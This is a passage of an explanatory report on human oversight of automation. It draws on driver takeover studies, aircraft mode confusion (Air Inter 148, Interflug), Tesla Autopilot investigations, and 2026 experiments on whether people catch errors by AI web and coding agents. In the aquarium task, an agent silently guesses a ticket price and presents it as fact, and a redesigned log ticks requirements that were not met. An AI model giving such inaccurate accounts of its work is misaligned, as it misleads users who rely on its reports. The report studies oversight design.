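Seeing the car make a mistake did not reliably get drivers to step in later. Halfway through the second experiment, the Volvo drifted into the next lane and stayed there for eight to 18 seconds unless the driver corrected it. Six of the 16 participants let it drift. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. These five may have regained their trust in the meantime, or may not have connected a steering error with a failure to detect an object.

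The 28% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a public road, because there was no other traffic, the obstacles were soft, and the participants knew they were in a test. Some of those who crashed remarked that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous, and two in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. There was also no group driving by hand, so it is unknown how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Supervising drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision.

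The most useful result for agents, whatever the exact percentage, is that many of these drivers failed to judge that something was wrong, which is the next condition for intervening. They had a working control, they were watching, and the obstacle was in plain view, but they assumed the car was about to deal with it. A ticket buyer who assumes that Saturday had sold out makes the same kind of mistake. OpenAI's Watch Mode checks only that the user is on the page, and nearly all the drivers who crashed would have passed a similar test.

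### An agent that acts every three seconds

The idea of a time budget applies to agents too, with steps in place of metres. Suppose an agent acts every three seconds, and its user needs 20 seconds to return to the window, read the step log and understand what has happened. The 20 seconds are an assumption. Driving experiments cannot supply this number, because a driver can see the hazard through the windscreen, while the user has to reconstruct the problem from a record of earlier actions. If the agent asks for help and carries on working, then by the time the user is ready it has taken

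$$\frac{20\ \text{seconds}}{3\ \text{seconds per step}} \approx 6.7\ \text{steps}$$

or about seven. If one of those seven steps is the payment, the user arrives too late. The agent must therefore either pause when it asks or ask seven steps early.

At three seconds per step, a warning seven steps ahead gives the user 21 seconds. If they take 20 seconds to return, they have one second left to act. To add a ten-second buffer, like the one Liang and colleagues recommend for cars, the agent would have to ask ten steps ahead. A user who takes two minutes to return would need a warning 40 steps ahead even without a buffer, and no early warning is enough for someone who has gone out without their phone. A faster agent would have to ask more steps ahead, because at one step every half second, 20 seconds is 40 steps.

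Asking early also requires the agent to predict what is coming. An agent shopping for tickets can predict that it will reach a payment page, but not that it will misread the calendar, and once it has misread it, it has no reason to ask. Users also face a difficulty that drivers do not, because the order summary they need to check may not exist yet seven steps before the payment. It therefore seems best for the agent to give an early notice to bring the user back, then pause at the point where the decision has to be made. Regulation No. 157 follows a similar pattern for events that a car can foresee.

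Waiting is far more dangerous in a moving car than in most software. A car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres every second, whether or not anyone is ready to steer it. Most software can stop until the user responds. If an agent waits at a payment page all evening, the worst likely outcome is that the tickets sell out or the basket expires. For purchases, the designer can therefore remove the time pressure that made drivers in Gold's study brake too hard, and has little excuse for relying on users to react quickly.

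Some tasks are closer to driving because the agent does harm with each step, as when it is deleting files or sending messages. A request for the user to take over is already late if it comes after the first few steps. Stopping halfway can also cause trouble if the agent has moved half of a folder or cancelled one flight before booking its replacement. In these tasks, the agent has to pause before the first irreversible step.

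A pause also gives the user a clear sign that someone has to decide, which Victor's drivers never had, but it does not show what is wrong.

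## Mode confusion in aircraft and in Tesla Autopilot

The drivers in Victor's experiments knew that the car was driving itself but overestimated how well it would cope. People can also make a more basic mistake about what the automation is set to do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) explains this with a universal remote control. The same button has a different effect in each mode, so someone who presses power to start the DVD player turns off the television instead if the remote is in TV mode.

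A mode is a state of a system that determines what its controls do and how it behaves. Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode an automated system is in, and so about what it will do next. The person may fail to step in because they mistake a sign of trouble for normal behaviour, or they may step in with an action that does not do what they expect.

### How people lose track of the mode

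Modes are much harder to keep track of in airliners with "glass cockpits", which have computer screens in place of most dials, than on a remote control, which has few modes and where a mistake is obvious at once. An airliner's flight management system can fly a whole route that the pilots have entered in advance. The pilots can also use a separate panel to set a single heading, altitude or rate of descent. Both methods have their own modes, some of which interact. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots coped with such a system on the Boeing 737-300.

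The same action can have different effects from one moment to the next. During take-off in a 737-300, an autothrottle can set the engine power. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes them forward again unless the pilot also switches it off. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

The system also changes modes by itself. If a pilot sets a rate of climb that the aircraft can't sustain at a safe speed, the system drops that rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. A pilot who doesn't notice the change will expect the aircraft to keep climbing at the rate they set.

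A pilot can change the mode without meaning to. Sarter and Woods describe a 1990 crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting it at that moment also activated a descent mode that left the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

Cockpits display the current mode, so in principle pilots can always check it. But a label such as "V/S" only names the mode, and the pilot has to remember how that mode changes the meaning of the number next to it. A 1992 crash in France shows how serious the consequences of misreading that number can be.

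### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The crew had planned to use one runway but accepted a different approach to avoid a delay. The captain correctly calculated that it required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

The A320's autopilot let pilots command a descent as either an angle in degrees (flight path angle mode) or a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode). One knob set both values and one small window displayed them. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

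These are very different descents. For an aircraft with forward speed $v$ and descent angle $\gamma$, the rate of descent is

$$r = v \tan\gamma$$

The aircraft had slowed to 180 knots, or about 18,200 feet per minute. Ignoring the wind, an angle of 3.3 degrees would have required

$$18{,}200 \times \tan 3.3^\circ \approx 1{,}050\ \text{feet per minute}$$

The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about three times as fast as planned, and hit a mountain just under a minute after the descent began. Eighty-seven people died.

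In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the Commission of Investigation could not establish exactly how the wrong descent happened. It thought the captain had probably either failed to change the mode, or intended to use vertical speed and dialled in the figure from his briefing out of habit. It considered a technical fault very unlikely.

Pilots could easily forget to change the mode. The mode button was in the middle of the panel and the knob was well to the right, next to an identical button that did something else. A pilot in a hurry could start the descent using only the knob. Air Inter's procedures required crews to select the angle mode before the final turn, but the air traffic controller was giving the captain headings to fly. The commission suggests he may have put off the change because the other mode made those headings easier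 to follow.

Whatever the original mistake, the crew had most of a minute to notice it. The commission reconstructed that minute from the flight recorders:

| Time before impact | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 58 s | Descent begins | Nobody calls out the new mode |
| 44 s | Descent passes 1,000 feet per minute, near the limit for this stage | No response |
| About 40 s | Vertical speed reading turns amber and stays amber | No response |
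| 28 s | Airspeed is too high | Captain extends the airbrakes |
| 18 s | Aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its position | Nobody makes the required height check |
| 16 s | Descent continues | Captain says they must watch that it doesn't descend; co-pilot is discussing the sideways alignment |
| 1 s | An automatic voice announces "two hundred" feet | No time to respond |

The airbrakes are the most telling entry. The captain noticed that the aircraft was speeding up and used them to slow it, but he apparently never asked why it was gaining speed on a gentle descent. The commission concluded that he had almost total confidence that the autopilot would do what he had asked of it, "or what he thought it had been asked to do".

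The displays made it hard to correct this belief. In the window, the number was three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. The pilots' main display also showed the mode and drew a white box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot had to look almost directly at the label to read it. That display showed the targets for speed, heading and altitude, but not for the descent.

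Another instrument, the flight director, compares the aircraft's path with the path the autopilot is trying to fly, so it cannot show that the autopilot's instructions are wrong. Its bars were centred, the normal sign that all is well, because the aircraft was following those instructions perfectly.

Bad display design was one of several problems, though the commission said it could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the cockpit's layout and the accident. The captain had only about 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the two men had never flown together and communicated poorly. They had also come out of their turn off course, so they had good reason to concentrate on their sideways alignment.

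A ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of flying into terrain, might have helped, but Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with one. The commission calculated that the alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Crews took five or six seconds on average to react, and the autopilot needed another seven to stop the descent, which would have left about five seconds to spare.

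Even so, the commission declined to say that an alarm would have saved the flight. At one large airline, crews had continued their approach after 60% of about 300 such alarms. A badly designed approach into Strasbourg could have set off false alarms, and a crew that had learned to ignore them would probably have ignored the real one. The commission thought it highly likely that the crew would have responded if they had had better procedures and regular training.

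### Showing the consequence

In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the commission asked for the descent target to appear on the main display and for the window to use an unambiguous format. Airbus changed the window so that it shows a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300" instead of "-33". According to the FAA, the main display now shows the target as well. The commission's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993) records that the French authorities had already warned airlines about the two modes and asked them to check that crew procedures protected against confusing the two.

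The new format is a good fix because pilots no longer have to read a small label to know what the number means, but it helps only pilots who look at the window. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested how well pilots notice the same error from the aircraft's behaviour. Twelve active airline pilots flew simulator approaches in flight path angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, which caused a steep descent. Ten of the twelve did not notice the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its intended path.

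The experiment was small, and because the experimenter changed the mode, the pilots had no action of their own to remember and double-check. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss Air Inter 148 as the failure of one inexperienced and uncommunicative crew. The commission had also found that many pilots made this type of error during A320 training.

### Pushing against the autopilot

Unlike the Air Inter crew, the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 tried to take control on 11 February 1991, but their efforts made the situation worse.

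An aircraft was landing at Moscow when the controller told the crew to abandon the approach because the runway was occupied. The autopilot began a standard climb. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the controls forward, believing that this would disengage the autopilot. Instead, the autopilot stayed on and trimmed the tail to raise the nose, counteracting his input.

The sustained force on the controls later disconnected the autopilot, but the pilots didn't notice. The tail was still trimmed to raise the nose and the engines were at high power. The aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived four times in about six minutes before the crew regained control. None of the 109 people on board was hurt.

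The crew was wrong about the autopilot twice within about a minute. First they thought it was off when it was on, and then they didn't notice when it switched off. Both times, their physical effort made them think they were in control. Someone who has intervened may therefore need to know the current mode even more than someone who is only watching.

### What experienced pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods used a survey and a simulator experiment to study how common mode confusion is among competent pilots on ordinary flights, which two accidents cannot show.

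The survey went to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed there were modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high. Experience with other glass cockpits seemed to help a lot. Only 11% of the 19 pilots with that experience said there were modes and features they didn't understand, compared with 54% of the 104 pilots without it.

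The survey also asked for examples. Twenty-eight reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Others described a descent that did not start at the expected point, or an approach mode that a pilot could not switch off when the air traffic controller suddenly asked for a turn.

Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for the experiment. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and had an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers built the known trouble spots into the flight and asked the pilots questions during its quiet periods.

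| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 included switching off the autothrottle without prompting |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew |
| Leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent | 3 of 20 knew all three methods; 7 knew none |

Most pilots managed routine tasks, such as changing a route or entering a holding pattern. They knew enough to make the system work on a normal day, so they had few occasions to discover what they didn't know. Some pilots did not apply their knowledge of the autothrottle when describing how they would abandon the take-off, though they could explain its behaviour afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. It is a reason to doubt that a good explanation on a help page will help a user in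 the middle of a task.

In another test, the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. People are evidently much worse at noticing when something disappears than when something appears.

On 11 occasions, pilots also entered a new target and then forgot to activate a mode that would follow it. Nine of these involved pilots still in training. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the system like a colleague, who would understand that a new altitude was an instruction to go there.

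The scenario was designed to be difficult, so these results do not show how often pilots make mistakes on an average flight. Several tests also relied on what pilots said they would do. Still, these professional pilots had far more training than any driver or user of a shopping agent receives.

Sarter and Woods's first remedy was fewer and simpler modes. They also wanted training that let pilots practise changing between modes in realistic situations, and displays that showed what the automation was doing and would do next. They suggested announcing mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often busy. Progress on training was slow. Mumaw (2000), in a presentation about a Boeing 747-400 simulator study, still listed as a concern the lack of clear guidance on monitoring a glass cockpit.

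### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. It has far fewer modes than an airliner, but its drivers need no special licence. A driver who is wrong about the mode may also have only a second or two to notice the mistake.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because of a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents (NHTSA, 2022). In June 2022 the agency extended the investigation to find out whether Autopilot worsened risky behaviour by making the driver's supervision less effective (NHTSA, *EA22002 Close Resume*, 2024).

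NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It also found that drivers often took evasive action late or not at all, regardless of Tesla's hardware version. This is consistent with both complacency and mode confusion.

Another group of crashes is closer to what happened to the Interflug crew. Teslarati (2024) reported 111 crashes in which drivers had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer. A driver who doesn't know they have switched Autosteer off will expect the car to stay in its lane.

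The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot fsd nhtsa investigation report crash death* reports a related criticism from NHTSA. Other makers' systems stayed on when drivers adjusted the steering, but Autopilot disengaged, which the regulator thought discouraged drivers from staying involved. If a small correction turns off the automation, drivers have a reason to avoid small corrections, which are also a good way to stay alert.

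Pressing the accelerator is another kind of partial takeover. In a fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home after its driver pressed the pedal all the way down. US accident investigators found that this "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The finding does not establish what the driver believed the car was doing, so the crash is not a proven case of mode confusion.

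### The recall and its aftermath

On 12 December 2023, Tesla announced a recall of about two million cars. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised a software update to strengthen them and reduce mode confusion. The update included more prominent reminders and extra checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were supervising would lose access to Autosteer.

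Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard adds another setting for people to lose track of, and those who most need it may be the most likely to turn it off.

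PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that the regulator's testers found no difference between updated and older cars in when driver warnings began with the camera obscured. This result covers only that condition. The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash, but we cannot tell whether it prevented some without knowing how far the updated cars had driven and how often similar cars had crashed before the update.

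According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the update by 28 January 2026. That is an impressive completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers behave any differently.

In March 2026, the regulator also stepped up a separate investigation into poor camera visibility in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which drivers must still supervise. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system either failed to detect that visibility had deteriorated or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In effect, the car had entered a mode with reduced camera visibility, and the driver could not tell from the display. The investigation will examine an updated system for detecting reduced visibility.

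Driver reminders are worth keeping despite the recall's troubles. Experiments by Victor and Llaneras suggest that reminders can keep drivers' eyes on the road and, if they become more insistent, help some drivers step in.

But reminders do not show drivers which mode the car is in. A driver can respond to every reminder, keep both hands on the wheel, and still believe that Autosteer is on when it is off. An automated car therefore needs clearer modes as well as better reminders.

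### What an agent's user may get wrong

The evidence so far comes from pilots and drivers, so applying it to consumer agents is an inference. But agents also have modes, and many are less visible than a cockpit switch.

Some agents, such as Magentic-UI, propose a plan before carrying it out. If the museum visitor types "make it Saturday" during planning, the agent only has to change a line of text. If it has already begun to act, there may be Sunday tickets in the basket or charged to the saved card. It does less harm to think the agent is acting when it is still planning. Like the pilots who entered a target without activating it, a user might correct the plan, go to lunch and return to find that the agent was waiting for someone to press "Start".

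Whether the agent will ask before it acts matters more. A user who expects a prompt before any payment can reasonably answer email while the agent works. But if they chose "always allow" three weeks ago, no prompt will come. Until the receipt arrives, they can't tell whether the agent has paid or hasn't yet reached the payment page. The pilots also overlooked a missing indicator, but they had a familiar place on the display to look for it.

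Users of coding agents already face this problem. Claude Code has several permission modes, and Kiro users can start a session with all tools trusted. Someone who moves between trusted and ordinary sessions has to remember which one they are in, and the two may look identical until the agent does something that would ordinarily need approval.

Users may also be wrong about whether the agent is running. With Operator's Watch Mode, switching tabs stopped the agent in an email inbox but not on an ordinary site. A user who learned from the inbox that leaving the page pauses the agent would be wrong when shopping. An always-on agent such as a dot keeps working even after the user ends the conversation.

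The hardest case is a partial takeover. Suppose the user sees "Sunday" in the agent's browser and changes it to Saturday. If the agent is still working from its original plan, it may treat the new date as an error and change it back. If the agent has stopped, the user may walk away expecting it to finish the booking. Operator's takeover mode dealt with this by having the user explicitly hand control back, but a user who makes one quick correction may not think of it as a takeover.

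The Interflug incident supports having an agent give up control as soon as the user touches anything, but NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot is a reason not to let every small correction switch the automation off. Car designers have to choose between these because someone must be steering at every moment. An agent can usually pause instead. It could stop when the user clicks or types in its browser, show what has changed, and offer a button to continue with the new date. The user would then keep the agent's help and know who has control.

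A good display would show the consequence of a mode, as "-3300" does. A label such as "Auto" requires the user to remember what the agent may do in that mode. "Can spend up to €60 without asking" is much harder to misunderstand. This information should appear where the user is already looking, and when the agent changes modes by itself, the display should add a new signal instead of just removing an old one.

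Sarter and Woods's preference for fewer modes is probably a better starting point than labels, because a label can't help someone who is looking at another window. A maker could let permissions expire when a task ends, so that the agent goes back to asking before it pays. Users would have less to remember, but they would also see more prompts, and people who see the same prompt often enough tend to stop reading it.

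## Two experiments on noticing errors in an agent's visible work

A step log gives an agent's user a written account of what the automation has done and why, which the Air Inter crew did not have. If people can find mistakes in that account, a maker has good reason to rely on them to step in. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether people can. One had people check the answers of a web agent that keeps a detailed log. The other planted faults in a programming agent's code. Some of these faults made an automatic test fail, while others gave no sign.

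### Three tasks at once

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, with 12 people in each. One side of the interface shows a text log with the task, the planned steps, a line for each click or search, and a short summary of each group of actions. A "Final Answer" appears there when the agent finishes. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works and keeps screenshots. An icon next to each action in the log opens the screenshot taken at that point.

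Participants in the first experiment worked for a large technology company and knew about AI agents, but had never used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once because the researchers wanted them to divide their attention. They could change the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.

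| Task | Wrong at the end | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart held two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent usually failed to scroll to the site's appetiser recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent usually guessed the price of a child's ticket |

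The aquarium task involved two adults and two children, aged five and two, who planned to visit four times in a year. The agent had to find the price of each kind of ticket, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of annual passes. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price, so it made an estimate and used it in the sum like any other number. Over four visits, a $5 error in one child's ticket changes the total by $20, and the total still looks plausible.

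Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right answer. Their attempts failed at a later condition, which is that the person's action must take effect. The task had other traps. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed each wanted to handle it differently. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people realised this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

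Most participants found the log wordy, repetitive and much longer than they wanted to read. Many looked at the final answer first and opened the log only if something seemed odd. This is a sensible way to save time and catch absurd answers, but when an answer is wrong but plausible, the user never reaches the line where the agent made its guess. One participant saw that the agent had strayed from the aquarium's official site, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

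Some of the errors people let through were acceptable to them. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. Others changed their minds about what they wanted when they saw the results. The researchers scored each attempt against the user's revised goal, but an agent's maker who looked only at the logs would have trouble telling a missed error from a tolerated one.

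### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

If the log is too long, a good summary might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs on 12 people from a large technology company, eight of whom had taken part before. The participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back after it had finished. They then judged whether its answer was right. The researchers made the summaries by hand:

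- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written answer with citations that opened the relevant screenshots
- a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

The full log was available alongside each summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
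| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People using the list of requirements and assumptions did best at judging both right and wrong answers, so they were not simply more suspicious. But the samples are tiny, and the percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, a difference of only six between the best and worst designs. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and the errors in one set may have been easier to find. People spent about a third longer with the list, which could explain some of its advantage.

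The scoring was also uneven. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers counted this as correct when it was a fair reading of the evidence. This applied to both wrong answers in the citation set but only one in each of the other sets. The ranking is a useful hint for designers, but it doesn't measure how much better one summary is than another.

The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way, which they took as proof that the answer was right. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

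A sound method can still produce a wrong answer if one step goes wrong. In one task, the agent had to find the worst-rated series starring Ted Danson that had more than one season and was available on Amazon Prime Video. A sensible person would list his series, check the seasons and availability, and compare the ratings. The agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the correct answer was *CSI: Cyber*. A flowchart of those steps would look the same with either title at the end. To find the error, the user has to look at what the agent read at each step, which a summary leaves out.

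Looking at the process does reveal one type of error, a missing step. One task was to find hiking trails recommended by people with children, and one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. The list of assumptions helped with another type, in which the agent had made a choice on the user's behalf. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A log of actions shows this poorly because a failed search looks much like a successful one.

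Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar weakness in plan-like displays. They showed 50 people a language model's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at noticing and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. The tasks were puzzles and factual questions with about four steps of reasoning, far fewer than in a typical agent's log.

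A maker who asks users which log design they like could therefore choose badly. Magentic-UI's participants ranked its full log last for general preference, but the eight who were also asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

### A better log and the same number of errors caught

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the best ideas into the log itself. The redesigned log kept every step and screenshot but highlighted the important parts. Below it, users saw a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, followed by the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took the user to the text and screenshot that supported it.

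Twelve new participants each checked four answers with the ordinary log and four with the redesigned one. Two answers in each set of four were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks this time and asked people to spend about five minutes on each answer.

Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements correct) to 77% (37 of 48). The effect size was 0.18, meaning the averages differed by 0.18 of the typical spread in scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the redesign could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

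The paper does not say how many wrong answers people caught with each log, but its averages for different groups of answers are precise enough to work this out:

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

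The redesigned log did not help people catch more errors, as the hit rate was 54% with both designs. Accuracy improved only because there were two fewer false alarms. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the redesigned log, compared with 271 with the original, although the confidence interval for that difference also includes zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who had accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who had accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led a user to check again before paying. With the redesigned log, the difference disappeared. The rise in confidence after a missed error was large, with an effect size of 0.85, but its interval of 0.01 to 1.88 only just excludes zero.

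The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations from the agent's own account of its work, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a tick. In the museum example, the list could show a tick beside "Tickets are for Saturday" even though the tickets were for Sunday. The user would then see the same mistake in both the log and the list, and might take the list as confirmation of the log. A checker that compared each requirement with the web page could avoid this, but the researchers did not test one.

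All three studies recruited staff of a large technology company who were used to AI agents. Ordinary users might be less able to spot a bad source, or they might be warier. In the studies of summaries and of the redesigned log, participants also knew their job was to find errors, and half or more of the answers were wrong. In the last study they could search the web, and many redid the task themselves. People checking a shopping agent between emails will rarely put in that much effort, so 54% is probably higher than a maker should expect from users at home.

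The review also took place after the agent had finished, so participants could recognise an error but not prevent it. This leaves open how well people do when they supervise an agent live.

### Faults with and without a warning

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared silent failures with failures that produce a warning, which the Magentic-UI studies did not do. The 36 participants could all program in Python. Each worked on six small programs with a coding agent that wrote its changes directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

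Participants had to get a set of automatic checks to pass before they could move on to the next task. The researchers told them in advance that these checks covered only the basics and did not guarantee correct code. Each person met three conditions twice. One of the tasks, which adds up the charges on a member's account, shows the difference between them:

| Condition | Agent's code | Automatic checks | Billing example |
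|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass | Refunds reduce the total |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass | Refunds have no effect on the total |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that exposes the problem | The result is empty |

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied widely across the six defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes, treating a class that ended at ten as overlapping with one that started at ten. The 39% average would therefore change with a different set of defects.

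Participants were usually confident in the finished program even when the defect remained, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 such tasks (79%). Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Skill was more strongly associated with fixing defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

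The 39% cannot be compared with a success rate for visible failures, because participants could not leave a task until the checks passed and so had to deal with every visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified these faults, but the design made them hard to miss. A failed check showed that something was wrong, and a comment pointed to the cause.

Those are also reasons to make failures visible. Because the check failed, people didn't have to spot the error themselves and had little left to judge, and the work was held up until someone acted. Bainbridge wanted the same for process plants, and an automatic check on the basket would do this for the Sunday tickets. But Dissanayake's experiment also shows the danger of a check that covers only part of the job. After running the test cases and the required check, one participant explained, "when both passed,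 I assumed the solution was correct".

### Where the checking broke down

Few participants accepted the code without looking at it. Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed the prompts, test runs and edits in all 71 silent-defect tasks to find where each attempt at checking stopped.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 | 92% |
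| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through every stage, which makes 28.

The largest loss by far came when people chose what to check. In 23 tasks they made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the billing task, this would probably not have revealed the error. Even a test with a cancelled charge would have passed, because the program handled cancellations correctly. To find the error, a participant had to think of refunds, enter a charge and an equal refund, and see that the total was not zero.

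This is harder than noticing a word on a screen, because there was no sign of trouble until the participant ran the right test. The Sunday tickets are an easier case, since the wrong day is already visible. The aquarium error is closer to the refund, because nothing in the final answer would look wrong until the user looked up the price of a child's ticket on the aquarium's website.

Five participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant. Four others recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Better evidence would not have helped these nine, though showing the expected result more clearly might have helped the first five.

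The study also shows why a maker cannot measure oversight by counting clicks. Most people who missed a defect had done some extra checking. Those who caught one had no keyboard activity for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and may have been reading or thinking during that time. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, but they spent some of that time repairing the code after finding the problem. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it.

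After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had actually performed. In the next three, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checking (91%, compared with 92% before), but their checks were better and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. The feedback may have taught them where to look for such defects, but they had also had more practice by then, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

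### How long one failure keeps people alert

In interviews before the main experiment, several people told Dissanayake and colleagues that an obvious mistake had made them start checking again. One had discovered that an AI cited an article that did not exist, and said that this "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some idea of how long this effect lasts.

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11 (9%). The difference was only just statistically significant, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

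This is weak evidence for a rapid decline. Twelve people contributed to the first figure and only six to the second. The paper also gives an overall rate of 40% for these 35 tasks, which would mean 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13. One group has only 11 tasks, so a single fix changes its rate by about 9 percentage points.

The pattern is also puzzling. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure only made people alert for a while, the rate should later have returned to about that level, but it fell far below it. A correct result may have reassured them, as reliable automation does in the research on complacency, or the six people in that group may have been unlucky or less skilled. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right.

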